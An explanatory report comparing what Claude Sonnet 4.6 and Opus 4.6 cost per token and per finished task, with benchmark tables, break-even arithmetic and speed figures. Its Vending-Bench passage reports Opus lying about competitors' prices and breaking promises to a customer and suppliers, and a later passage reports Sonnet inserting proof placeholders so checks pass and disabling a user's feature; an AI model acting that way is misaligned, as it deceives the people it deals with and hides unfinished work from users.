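Pro subscribers paid $20 a month before and after the release, so they got a better default model for the same fee. Every, a publication that reviewed the model at launch, identified Pro users who wanted a stronger model as likely to benefit. They saved money only if Sonnet 4.6 meant they didn't need to upgrade to a more expensive plan. ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, a price tracker, listed the next plan up, Max, at $100 a month or more in August 2026.

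Max subscribers had less to gain from a cheaper model. When Anthropic cut the Opus price in November 2025, it also removed the separate caps on Opus use and gave Max and Team Premium users about as many Opus tokens as they'd had with Sonnet. They could already use Opus for daily work without paying more. The end of the surcharge on long requests also favored Opus in Claude Code, because Max, Team and Enterprise plans now included its million-token context window, which had previously required paying for extra usage.

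In August, ChangeRadar listed the Enterprise plan at $20 per person per month plus usage at the same rates developers pay. Sonnet's 40% discount per token therefore applied to the usage part of these companies' bills.

### Was Sonnet cheap next to its rivals?

Sonnet 4.6 cost less than Opus 4.6 but slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was on sale by mid-March 2026. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) lists GPT-5.4's price in May as $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those rates, the example job would have cost $55, compared with $60 on Sonnet 4.6 and $100 on Opus 4.6. Reading from a cache was also slightly cheaper on GPT-5.4, at $0.25 per million tokens compared with Sonnet's $0.30.

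GPT-5.4 came out slightly later than GPT-5.2, the model in Anthropic's launch comparison, so these prices are only a rough guide to the market in February. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so a million input tokens is not exactly the same amount of text for GPT-5.4 as for Sonnet. A difference of about 8% is too small to settle a choice between the two, and Sonnet's price was ordinary for a strong model that spring.

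### The end of $3/$15

Four months later, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 below the usual Sonnet price. The original version of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), published on 30 June, listed a price of $2/$10 until 31 August, with a planned return to $3/$15 after that. On 10 August, Anthropic made the lower price permanent.

The cut did not apply to Sonnet 4.6, which still cost $3/$15 in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), effective 31 August. Customers who stayed with it paid 50% more per token than they would have for its successor.

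The saving from switching was smaller than those prices suggest, because Sonnet 5 has a new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. The same text could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens, according to 吕 (2026) in *限时打折引流，Anthropic发布变相涨价版中端模型*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Text that cost $3 to send to Sonnet 4.6 would therefore cost between $2 and $2.70 to send to Sonnet 5, a saving of 10% to 33%. At the planned $3/$15, it would have cost up to $4.05, which is why the article called the launch a price rise in disguise. Anthropic avoided that rise by making the discount permanent.

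Sonnet 5.5 kept the $2/$10 price in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model cost up to 30% less per task than Sonnet 5 in the company's tests, because it typically needed far fewer tokens.

Anthropic also cut the Opus price again, to $4/$20 for Opus 5.5, which left the newest Sonnet at half the price of the newest Opus. But reading from a cache now costs $0.20 per million tokens on both, so an agent that spends much of its budget rereading stored text saves less than half by running on Sonnet.

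## What did a finished task cost?

Sonnet 4.6 cost 40% less per token than Opus 4.6, but its cost per finished task ranged from 61% less to slightly more. The two models rarely used the same number of tokens, and on many tests Sonnet used more. On the Artificial Analysis index, the broadest comparison available, Sonnet cost 16% less.

| Test | Effort setting | Sonnet 4.6's cost compared with Opus 4.6's |
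|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 (running a simulated business) | Max | 61% lower |
| Building a web application | High | 49% lower |
| Artificial Analysis index (ten tests) | Max | 16% lower |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Max | About the same |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | Max | Slightly higher |

Four of the five comparisons come from runs at max effort, which is above the default, so they are a better guide to the cost of Sonnet's best published scores than to what a customer would pay at the default settings.

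### When does the discount run out?

The cost of a task in dollars is

(input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000,

where the prices are per million tokens. Sonnet's input and output prices are both three-fifths of Opus's. If Sonnet uses *r* times as many tokens as Opus, in the same mix of input and output, its bill is 0.6*r* times as large. The bills are equal when 0.6*r* = 1, which gives

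*r* = 5/3, or about 1.67.

Sonnet costs less than Opus only when this token ratio is below 1.67. At a ratio of 1.25 it saves 25%, at 1.5 it saves 10%, and at 2 it costs 20% more.

In October 2025, Opus cost five times as much per token as Sonnet, so Sonnet would have had to use five times as many tokens to cost as much on a task. Few customers would have needed to count tokens to know that Sonnet was cheaper. After Anthropic cut the Opus price in November, a Sonnet model that used somewhat more tokens than Opus could lose most of its cost advantage.

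The mix of input and output tokens matters because output costs five times as much as input. The job from the previous section, with 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, costs $100 on Opus. With the same input, Sonnet could produce 4.67 million output tokens, 2.33 times as many as Opus, for $100. Counting each output token as five input tokens makes different mixes comparable. On that count, Sonnet always breaks even with Opus when it uses 5/3 as many tokens.

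Sonnet loses its price advantage after fewer extra steps than its 40% discount suggests, because an agent resends the conversation at each step, making each step cost more than the last. For the agent in the previous section, 50 steps of uncached input cost $17.25 on Opus. Sonnet reaches the same cost at 67 steps, or about a third more. With caching, the break-even point rises only to about 70 steps.

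### Professional work

Sonnet 4.6 used enough tokens to pass the break-even point on GDPval-AA, the test of professional work on which it narrowly outscored Opus 4.6. Over the 220 tasks, Artificial Analysis counted 280 million tokens for Sonnet 4.6, 160 million for Opus 4.6 and 58 million for Sonnet 4.5. That is about 1.3 million tokens per task for Sonnet 4.6 and 730,000 for Opus 4.6.

Sonnet used 280/160 = 1.75 times as many tokens as Opus, so with the same mix of input and output tokens, its bill should be 0.6 × 1.75 = 1.05 times Opus's. Artificial Analysis did find that Sonnet cost slightly more. If a tenth of each model's tokens were output, the run would have cost $1,176 on Sonnet ($5.35 per task) and $1,120 on Opus ($5.09 per task).

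When Opus 4.6 came out, Artificial Analysis described it as the most expensive model it had tested on GDPval-AA. Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic's cheaper line, came out twelve days later and cost even more to run on the same benchmark.

Sonnet may have cost more because it took more steps, or worked with longer files and conversations, so more text went back to the model each time. Its long reasoning probably isn't the main cause, because Sonnet was also slightly more expensive when Artificial Analysis ran both models without thinking.

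The increase over older models was larger. Sonnet 4.6 did far better work than Sonnet 4.5 but used 4.8 times as many tokens, at the same prices. A customer who upgraded and chose max effort would have paid nearly five times as much for this work if the mix of token types stayed the same.

Sonnet 4.6 probably cost more than November's Opus 4.5 as well. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.6 used 30% to 60% more tokens than Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 used roughly 100 to 123 million tokens. With a similar mix of tokens, Sonnet 4.6's bill would have been 37% to 68% higher than Opus 4.5's. Anthropic's claim that Sonnet could do work that had required an Opus model holds up well on this test, but at max effort Sonnet did not do that work for less money.

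### A broader set of tests

The Artificial Analysis index includes GDPval-AA and nine other tests. Artificial Analysis spent $2,088 to run it on Sonnet 4.6 and $2,486 on Opus 4.6, both at max effort, and about $733 on Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 therefore cost 16% less than Opus 4.6 but almost three times as much as Sonnet 4.5, which had the same list price.

Artificial Analysis also published output token counts, which can help explain why the saving was so small. Multiplying them by the output price gives the cost of output. Assuming the rest of the bill was for input at list price, dividing the remainder by the input price gives the number of input tokens. The last two rows below are estimated this way.

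| Index run | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $2,088 | $2,486 | $733 |
| Output tokens | 74 million | 58 million | 25 million |
| Cost of output | $1,110 | $1,450 | $375 |
| Remaining cost | $978 | $1,036 | $358 |
| Implied input tokens | 326 million | 207 million | 119 million |

Sonnet 4.6 wrote 28% more than Opus. If its input had also been 28% larger, it would have cost 23% less than Opus. But the table implies that its input was about 57% larger, which reduced the saving to 16%.

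Most of the extra input probably came from GDPval-AA, with little from the other nine tests. The two models differed by an estimated 119 million input tokens across all ten tests, and by 120 million total tokens on GDPval-AA alone. The GDPval-AA figure includes some output, so the close match may be partly luck.

Sonnet wrote 47 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 64% of its total output, and they cost $705. GDPval-AA cost at least $840, even if every token was charged at the lower input price. These two tests account for about three-quarters of Sonnet's bill. Artificial Analysis reports that Sonnet used more tokens on most of the other tests too, but the 16% saving mainly reflects very hard exam questions and long office tasks. A company with different work could easily see a different figure.

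Artificial Analysis left out discounts for cached input, which would have lowered both bills and probably helped Sonnet slightly more. If each model read 90% of its input from a five-minute cache and the rest was new, the remaining cost would fall to about $210 for Sonnet and $223 for Opus, for totals of $1,320 and $1,673. Sonnet would then cost 21% less than Opus, because caching lowers the price of input, and Sonnet exceeded Opus most on input. The cached share would be lower for exam questions, which mostly don't repeat earlier text.

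Opus 4.6 also used twice as many output tokens as Opus 4.5, for which Artificial Analysis counted 29 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, writes that the two models cost about the same to run on the index by default, and that adaptive thinking raised Opus 4.6's cost by 60%. This implies that Opus 4.5 cost around $1,550. Sonnet 4.6 cost about a third more than Opus 4.5 and scored one point higher.

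Sonnet cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost $2,304, even though OpenAI charged less per token, because the model wrote 130 million tokens.

### Where Sonnet used fewer tokens

The Vending-Bench 2 results go strongly the other way. In this test from Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It makes thousands of decisions as it finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, manages stock and sets prices as conditions change. The score is its final bank balance.

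| Vending-Bench 2 | Final balance | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, max effort | $7,204 | $265 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high effort | $6,625 | Not given |
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $682 |

Sonnet's run cost 61% less than Opus's, according to Anthropic, although its balance was only 10% lower. Sonnet's list price is 40% lower, so the rest of the saving implies that it used about 35% fewer tokens, weighted by price (265/682 ≈ 0.39, and 0.39/0.6 = 0.65).

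Anthropic doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the simulation ends after a year however the model works, whereas on GDPval-AA a model can keep revising a document until it stops or reaches the turn limit. Opus may also have worked harder at the business, which would use more tokens. Andon Labs, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that Opus 4.6 stood out for negotiating, optimizing prices and building a network of suppliers, and that it checked its own notes to see which suppliers were good.

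Opus cost $417 more to run than Sonnet but earned $813 more in the simulation. If the simulated money were real and the owner paid for the tokens, Opus would leave $7,335 after costs and Sonnet $6,939.

However, a real owner might object to how some of that money was earned. Opus promised a customer a refund for an expired item and never paid it. It also promised several suppliers that it would buy only from them, and lied about competitors' prices to get better deals. Opus had been told that only its balance counted. Andon Labs' account covers only Opus, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet used the same methods.

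Sonnet was also much cheaper in a coding experiment closer to ordinary use. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had models build the same application 90 times from one detailed specification. The application was a shared board where a team can post and discuss cards, with live updates. Mehta graded each result on 14 features and told the model which ones failed, so the costs include repairs. Both 4.6 models ran in Claude Code at high effort.

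| Condition | Sonnet 4.6, median cost | Opus 4.6, median cost | Sonnet's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | $1.40 (3 runs) | $2.74 (7 runs) | 49% |
| With a prompt asking for polished design | $1.82 (3 runs) | $3.12 (6 runs) | 42% |
| With a browser-testing tool | $3.74 (2 runs) | $3.47 (7 runs) | −8% |

Judging by the costs in the first row, Sonnet used about 85% as many tokens as Opus, at a lower price per token. The quality was similar, with Sonnet averaging 41.0 points out of 42 over all runs and Opus 40.7.

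The third row is based on only two Sonnet runs, which cost $2.57 and $4.90. They don't establish that Sonnet was generally more expensive with the tool, but they do show how easily the saving could disappear. The tool lets an agent open the application in a browser and look at it, which adds screenshots and other results to the conversation. In Mehta's runs with the newer Opus 4.7 at high effort, adding the tool left output roughly unchanged, but tokens read from the cache rose from 2.3 million to 5.3 million and the median cost rose by 42%. Mehta found no improvement in the software to justify the extra cost.

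The costs also varied a lot between identical runs. Opus's seven runs in the first row cost between $2.04 and $6.62, and the most expensive one produced the worst application. A customer who tried each model once could easily misjudge how much Sonnet saves. Mehta used a single programming task that most of the models could do nearly perfectly, so the results are weak evidence about harder work, where Sonnet might need more attempts.

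### What did extra effort buy?

Running Sonnet at max effort sometimes cost a lot for no visible gain. Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 Gives You Flexibility* quotes ARC Prize's results, in which Sonnet cost $2.72 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2 and $1.45 on the easier ARC-AGI-1. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize wrote that this was about the same as Opus 4.6, which he had not expected.

If the costs were exactly equal, Sonnet used 1.67 times as many tokens as Opus. But "around the same" is imprecise. If Sonnet was 10% cheaper, it used 1.5 times as many tokens, and if it was 20% cheaper, it used 1.33 times as many.

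Sonnet also solved fewer of the puzzles than Opus, which raises its cost per correct answer. At $2.72 per attempt and a score of 58.3%, Sonnet cost $4.67 per puzzle solved. Opus scored 68.8%, so it would have cost less per puzzle solved at any price below $3.21 per attempt.

Kamradt asked Anthropic about the cost, and together they hypothesized that Sonnet had used nearly all of the 120,000 thinking tokens ARC Prize allowed, because hard puzzles lead a model to reason up to its limit. Mowshowitz's post suggests instead that Sonnet treated max effort as an instruction to use extra tokens even when they did not help.

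The scores give some support to the second explanation. On two of the four tests for which Anthropic gives results at both high and max effort, Sonnet did slightly better at high.

| Test | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| OpenRCA (tracing software failures) | 27.9% | 26.4% |
| Finance Agent (company filings) | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| Vending-Bench 2 (final balance) | $6,625 | $7,204 |

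These differences are small enough to be luck. The OpenRCA gap, for example, is five cases out of 335. But a customer paying for max effort would want a clearer improvement.

The best evidence that more tokens can help Sonnet comes from BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts online. As Anthropic raised the limit per question from 1 million tokens to 3 million and then 10 million, Sonnet's score rose from 64.7% to 74.0%. Sonnet answered about 63 more of the 1,266 questions correctly after the first increase, and about another 55 after the second.

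The second increase allowed much more spending for a slightly smaller gain. At the uncached input price, 3 million tokens cost $9 and 10 million cost $30. A question that used the full allowance could therefore cost $21 more, though most questions probably needed far fewer tokens.

More tokens may have helped on BrowseComp because each search can bring in new information. An ARC puzzle gives the model everything it needs at the start, so a model that has missed the rule can only reexamine the same few grids.

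Even at max effort, the models can reason briefly on easy questions. On 100 general-knowledge questions in English, Anthropic measured a median of 246 thinking tokens for Sonnet 4.6, 191 for Opus 4.6 and 437 for Sonnet 4.5. At those medians, thinking cost about 0.37 cents per question on Sonnet 4.6 and 0.48 cents on Opus, so Sonnet was 23% cheaper. Sonnet 4.6 also used 44% fewer thinking tokens than Sonnet 4.5, even though it wrote three times as much on the index. Adaptive thinking evidently made Sonnet cheaper on easy questions and much more expensive on hard ones.

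Turning thinking off to save that fraction of a cent would have been a poor choice, because Sonnet 4.6 scored about seven points higher with thinking at max effort than without it on the full set of questions in 42 languages.

### Cost curves for later models

Results for later Claude models show more clearly how cost rises with effort. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs on ARC-AGI-2 at three settings:

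| Opus 4.8 | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium effort | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |

Raising effort from low to medium added 9.5 points and cost 71 cents more per puzzle. Raising it from medium to high added less than half a point for another 35 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize has no score for max effort because timeout errors kept Opus 4.8 from completing the test at that setting.

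Switching Opus 4.8 from high to low effort cut the cost by 39%, almost the same as the per-token discount from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6. A customer can therefore save money by lowering the effort setting instead of changing models. At low effort, Opus 4.8 scored higher than Sonnet 4.6 did at max effort and cost about $1 less per puzzle, though Opus 4.8 is the newer model.

Extra effort stops helping at different points for different models. Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at max, a gain of two or three puzzles. According to LLM Reference's *ARC-AGI-2*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.75% at xhigh, a newer setting just below max, and slightly less, 92.5%, at max. ARC Prize says scores usually level off as models spend more time thinking.

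Extra effort can help much more in programming. When Mehta raised Opus 4.7 from high to xhigh, the share of applications that worked perfectly on the first try rose from 5 in 18 to 16 in 18. The median cost of runs without any added tool or prompt rose only from $3.06 to $3.33. Mehta had to point out 16 faults in the high runs and only three in the xhigh runs, and the programmer time saved is likely worth far more than the extra 27 cents.

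Sonnet 4.6 has no xhigh setting, so the next step up from high is max. Mehta tried max once, with the prompt asking for polished design. That run cost $2.90, compared with $1.69 to $2.27 for the three runs at high effort. The application scored 41 out of 42, within the range of the three high-effort scores. One run is too few to tell whether the extra money was wasted.

Some early users thought Sonnet wasted effort in daily work too. Mowshowitz quotes one who twice watched it work on a bug for about ten minutes. When interrupted, it apologized for going down a rabbit hole and gave a two-line fix. Another user found it much more prone than Opus to "fruitless thrashing". But a third, who had used it for most tasks over five days, barely noticed a difference from Opus and considered it worth "the 30% savings". If the bill actually fell by that much, Sonnet used about 17% more tokens than Opus.

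Opus 4.6 could also be expensive. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, it used an average of 32,000 output tokens per request, which cost 80 cents. The test's author, Håvard Ihle, had to lower the effort setting on five tasks because Opus sometimes ran out of tokens before finishing. Because of the cost, he ran each task only twice instead of the usual five times.

### Sonnet 5 and other cheap tokens

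The next Sonnet model had the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per index task at max effort, about 15% more than Opus 4.8 and about twice as much as Sonnet 4.6. These figures use the $3/$15 price, at which Sonnet 5 was 40% cheaper per token than Opus 4.8. To cost 15% more per task, it must have used about 1.9 times as many tokens, weighted by price.

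Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more output per task than Sonnet 4.6, though some of that increase may come from its new tokenizer. On the two agentic tests of professional work, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, it also took about three times as many turns. The extra output alone therefore can't explain why the cost per task doubled.

At Sonnet 5's actual price of $2/$10, however, the cost per task falls by a third to about $1.53, 23% less than the roughly $1.99 for Opus 4.8. The lower price also means Sonnet 5 could use up to 2.5 times as many tokens as Opus 4.8 before costing more, up from 1.67 times. It used 1.9 times as many.

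Sonnet 5 at max effort cost a third more per task than Sonnet 4.6, which cost roughly $1.15 in the same comparison, even though Sonnet 5's price per token was a third lower. Customers who wanted to spend less could lower the effort setting. On GDPval-AA, Sonnet 5 took about six times as many turns at max effort as at low.

The gap between token prices and task costs can be even larger for other companies' models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Solar Mini 4, from the Korean company Upstage, cost about five times as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at max effort, although their token prices were similar.

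Two Qwen models, which ran on a local computer, were an extreme case in Mehta's study. Claude Code estimated their bills at $41 and $179 based on the number of tokens they used, compared with a median of about $3.60 for the Claude models. Nobody paid those amounts, and it isn't clear what token price Claude Code assumed. But the two models used an enormous number of tokens and still produced the worst applications in the study.

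## When did it make sense to choose Sonnet over Opus?

Sonnet 4.6 made sense for people who paid by the token and whose failed tasks did little harm or were easy to catch. Opus 4.6 was the better choice where mistakes did serious harm or were hard to spot, and for subscribers who could use either model at no extra charge. Sonnet was faster than Opus with thinking off, but took longer to start its answer at max effort.

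### Counting the cost of failure

A cheap model can be an expensive choice if someone has to repair its mistakes. Suppose a model costs *c* per task and succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure costs the user a further *L* in repairs, delay or lost business. The expected cost of a task is then

*c* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

Comparing this sum for the two models shows that Sonnet (s) is cheaper than Opus (o) when

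*L* < (*c*ₒ − *c*ₛ) / (*p*ₒ − *p*ₛ).

The top of the fraction is what Sonnet saves per task, and the bottom is how much more often it fails. The figures below are illustrative. The first pair of success rates is close to the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the second to their scores on ARC-AGI-2. The costs assume either the full 40% discount or the 16% saving on the Artificial Analysis index.

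| Illustrative case | Sonnet | Opus | Sonnet is cheaper if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar success rates, 40% saving | $0.60, 79% | $1.00, 81% | $20.00 |
| Similar success rates, 16% saving | $0.84, 79% | $1.00, 81% | $8.00 |
| Different success rates, 40% saving | $0.60, 58% | $1.00, 69% | $3.64 |
| Different success rates, 16% saving | $0.84, 58% | $1.00, 69% | $1.45 |

For someone whose time costs $60 an hour, $20 pays for 20 minutes of repair work and $3.64 pays for less than four. The case for Sonnet is therefore good in the first row but weak in the third unless a failure costs almost nothing.

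Sonnet is the better choice when it costs less than Opus and succeeds at least as often, no matter how serious a failure would be. There is no reason to use it when it costs as much as Opus and fails more often, as apparently happened on ARC-AGI-2 at max effort.

The threshold is very sensitive to small differences in success rates. Anthropic's scores on SWE-bench Verified put Opus 1.2 points ahead, and Epoch AI's put it four points ahead. With a saving of 40 cents per task, those gaps give thresholds of about $33 and $10. Even if a company tested both models on 500 of its own tasks, it could measure a two-point gap only to within about three points either way. The rule gives a clear answer when a failure costs 50 cents or $500, but it often doesn't when a failure costs $15.

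*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) gives a more general version of this rule that also puts a price on waiting. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error in a hospital's medical notes probably costs more than $100, while one in an online shop's search results might cost $1. They calculate that a wrong medical diagnosis costs about $333, based on malpractice payouts and the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. That figure covers only the provider's cost and excludes the harm to the patient.

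Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors cost far more than tokens. In their tests on hard mathematics questions, models that reason before answering were worth their extra cost once a mistake cost more than a cent, assuming delays cost nothing. That threshold implies that the extra cost was at most a cent per question. An agent's task can cost a dollar or more, so Opus has to prevent more expensive mistakes to justify its price.

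### Retries, checking and unnoticed failures

The simple rule assumes one attempt per task. If a test catches every failure and the model tries again until it succeeds, the average number of attempts is 1/*p*. With a cost of *k* to check each attempt, a finished task costs

(*c* + *k*) / *p*.

In both of the table's cases where Sonnet costs 40% less per attempt, it is also cheaper per success if checking is free. It costs $0.76 per success against $1.23 for Opus when their success rates are similar, and $1.03 against $1.45 when the rates are further apart. If a person has to check the work, Sonnet's extra failures add to the cost because they have to be checked too. Opus becomes cheaper when a check costs more than about $15 in the first case, or more than $1.51 in the second, which would cover a minute and a half of a checker's time at $60 an hour.

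Retries help less than this formula suggests, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. On χ-Bench, the healthcare test, Sonnet succeeded on 26% of its attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 45 of the 75 tasks at least once in three tries, but it solved only 31.

Another option is to try Sonnet first and send only its failures to Opus. If checking the results is free, this costs less than using Opus for everything when Sonnet's success rate is higher than *c*ₛ/*c*ₒ, or 60% if both models use the same number of tokens. At a 79% success rate, the average cost is $0.81 per task instead of $1.00. At 58%, it is $1.02, slightly more than using Opus alone, though the two attempts may solve some tasks that a single Opus attempt would not.

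Such a system also needs to detect when the first model is wrong. Zellinger and Thomson found that a large model alone often beat a combination of small and large models once an error cost as little as 10 cents. The result depended heavily on how well they could measure the small model's uncertainty. With Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, the combination beat the large model at error costs of up to $10,000, even though Llama performed comparatively poorly on its own.

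Failures that nobody notices can cost far more than the rest. If nine failures in ten cost $2 to fix, but the tenth goes unnoticed and costs $200, the average is $21.80, above the $20 threshold. The models may also fail in different ways. If Sonnet's failures cost $5 on average and Opus's cost $3, Opus is cheaper in the table's first case ($1.57 against $1.65), even though both failure costs are far below $20.

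Having a person check the output can easily cost more than the tokens. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend dividing the total cost, including human review and rework, by the number of results that pass a quality check. Their example is an automated review with 30,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which costs 10.5 cents at Sonnet 4.6's prices. The same tokens would cost 17.5 cents on Opus 4.6. At 1,000 reviews a day, Sonnet would save $25,550 a year, but the 7 cents saved on each review pays for about four seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour.

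### The case for Sonnet

Every's *Sonnet 4.6 delivers Opus-close performance at half the price* argued for using Sonnet inside products. Every had been spending up to $1,000 a day to run its ghostwriting product, Spiral, on Opus, and estimated that Sonnet would roughly halve the bill.

At list prices, the bill would be $600, not $500. To reach $500, Sonnet would have to use about 17% fewer tokens than Opus. If Sonnet saved 16%, as it did on the Artificial Analysis index, the bill would be $840, and it might not fall at all on work like GDPval-AA, where Artificial Analysis (2026) found Sonnet slightly more expensive. A ghostwriter probably needs less long reasoning than those tests, so $600 is a reasonable guess. Every published its estimate a day after the release, so it could not have based the estimate on a real bill.

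The case for Sonnet is stronger at high volume because small savings add up and a company can afford to test whether Sonnet is good enough. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement wrote that Sonnet had "meaningfully closed the gap with Opus on bug detection", which let the customer run more reviewers in parallel without spending more. At equal token use, five Sonnet reviewers cost the same as three Opus reviewers. If each Opus reviewer had a 50% chance of catching a given bug and each Sonnet reviewer had a 45% chance, three Opus reviewers would catch it 88% of the time and five Sonnet reviewers 95%. These figures assume that reviewers miss bugs independently, but copies of one model are likely to miss some of the same bugs, so the real advantage would be smaller.

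Several users quoted by Mowshowitz liked Sonnet for well-defined jobs. One thought Opus was uneconomical for refactoring when the changes were already clear, and another found Sonnet just as good for setting up software and explaining code. Anthropic recommended Opus for refactoring, but that is compatible with the first user's view if the hard part of refactoring is deciding what to change.

Others used Sonnet for subtasks that Opus delegated. In Claude Code, Opus can assign a job such as searching the code to a cheaper model, often Haiku. One user wanted Sonnet in that role so that Opus would stop "delegating to a toy model", and another found that Sonnet searched for longer and got better results. A third was happy with Haiku for large, repetitive jobs and saw no need for anything between Haiku and Opus.

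### The case for Opus

Mowshowitz recommended Opus for most purposes when it was available, partly to avoid spending time on the choice. The exceptions were high-volume work where Sonnet was known to be good enough, and computer use, where Sonnet seemed "outright superior". The two models tied on OSWorld-Verified, which supports using Sonnet for computer use but not the claim that it was better.

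This advice is strongest for people whose subscription includes both models. Choosing Opus adds nothing to their bill, so *c*ₒ − *c*ₛ is zero and any advantage in quality justifies the choice. Usage limits complicate this a little. One user thought Sonnet was good for people without a Max plan who had "boring easy tasks" and wanted to save their Opus allowance for harder ones.

For people who did pay by the token, the main argument for Opus was that Sonnet could waste their time. One of Mowshowitz's readers always used the smartest model, except in scripts, because mistakes used up "both attention and usage". Another found in early tests that Sonnet called tools too readily, even when it didn't need them. This is consistent with Sonnet's high token use on GDPval-AA, as are the reports of long, fruitless searches.

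Every's reviewers had similar trouble, although one used Sonnet for a full programming workflow and found no reason to think it was less smart than Opus 4.6. When that reviewer had a problem with the settings for connecting outside tools, Sonnet "spun in circles", while Opus solved it on the first try. Another reviewer asked for a plan to redesign a homepage. Sonnet asked what to name the separate copy of the code it could experiment in, then started rewriting the homepage before getting an answer.

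The most worrying reports are about work that could pass for finished. One user found that Sonnet kept "simplifying" mathematical proofs by inserting `sorry`, a placeholder that lets a proof checker accept a step without a proof. Another reported that when a problem seemed hard, Sonnet disabled a feature the user needed and suggested dealing with it later. Failures like these are harmful if nobody checks the work closely, though Anthropic's early testers reported fewer false claims of success from Sonnet 4.6 than from Opus 4.5.

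All of these accounts are anecdotes. They show that the failures happened and what they were like to deal with, but not how often they happened or whether Opus would have avoided them. Mowshowitz's readers chose to comment, and most didn't give their settings. Every did compare both models, but only on the settings problem.

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) gives a practical way to respond to such failures. If Claude had the information it needed and clearly tried but still got the answer wrong, the user should choose a larger model. If Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, the user should raise the effort setting. Hallie, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, was writing about newer models, but the test is just as useful for the two 4.6 models. It suggests using Opus for the `sorry` proofs, since the user saw a gap in intelligence.

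### Which was faster?

Reviewers disagreed about speed. Every's reviewers expected Sonnet to be much faster than Opus but found it "nearly the same", while several of Mowshowitz's readers called it faster or very fast. Artificial Analysis' measurements suggest that both could be right, because the difference in speed depends on how much the model thinks.

The table combines figures for Sonnet 4.6 with two sets of figures for Opus 4.6, one from the model page and one from the release page. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

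| Measurement | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output speed, no thinking | 56 tokens per second | 46 tokens per second |
| Output speed, max effort | 57 tokens per second | 50–52 tokens per second |
| Wait before the answer starts, no thinking | 1.3 seconds | 2.2–2.7 seconds |
| Wait before the answer starts, max effort | 70 seconds | 28–44 seconds |
| Time to finish a 500-token answer, no thinking | 10 seconds | 13 seconds |
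| Time to finish a 500-token answer, max effort | 78 seconds | 38–54 seconds |

With thinking off, Sonnet was modestly faster than Opus. At max effort, it wrote slightly faster but took so much longer to start its answer that it finished much later.

These measurements date from late 2026, so they may not match what reviewers saw in February. They also vary between readings. *Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of the companies that host the model, lists Sonnet at 48.6 tokens per second on Anthropic's service, barely faster than Opus in the table. Sonnet reached 89.3 tokens per second on Amazon's service, so changing the host could speed up a response more than changing the model.

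Sonnet's quick start matters most in live conversation and hardly at all to someone waiting for a spreadsheet. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who ran an automated case manager that talks to people by phone, found that with thinking off, Sonnet 4.6 responded much sooner than Sonnet 4.5 and about as quickly as Haiku 4.5.

Opus users could also pay for speed. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Opus's fast mode produced output up to 2.5 times faster. From a base of 50 tokens per second, that would be up to 125, more than twice Sonnet's speed, but at ten times Sonnet's list price.

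For agents, the time to finish the whole task matters more than the speed of one response. In Vals AI's command-line test, Opus averaged about five minutes more per task than Sonnet. For someone whose time costs $60 an hour, waiting those extra five minutes costs about $5, more than 12 times the 40-cent saving on tokens in the first example. Waiting costs much less when the agent runs overnight or while its user does something else.

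### Using both models

Customers could use both models on the same task. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that lets Sonnet do the work and call Opus for advice. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Multilingual, Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. BestHub's *How Anthropic's Advisor Strategy Boosts Sonnet Scores by 2.7%* puts Sonnet alone at 72.1% and $1.09 per task, and Sonnet with the advisor at 74.8% and $0.96.

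Sonnet calls the advisor the same way it calls any other tool. Anthropic's servers then send Opus the full conversation, including the results of earlier tool calls, and Opus returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. Opus can't use tools or write anything the user sees.

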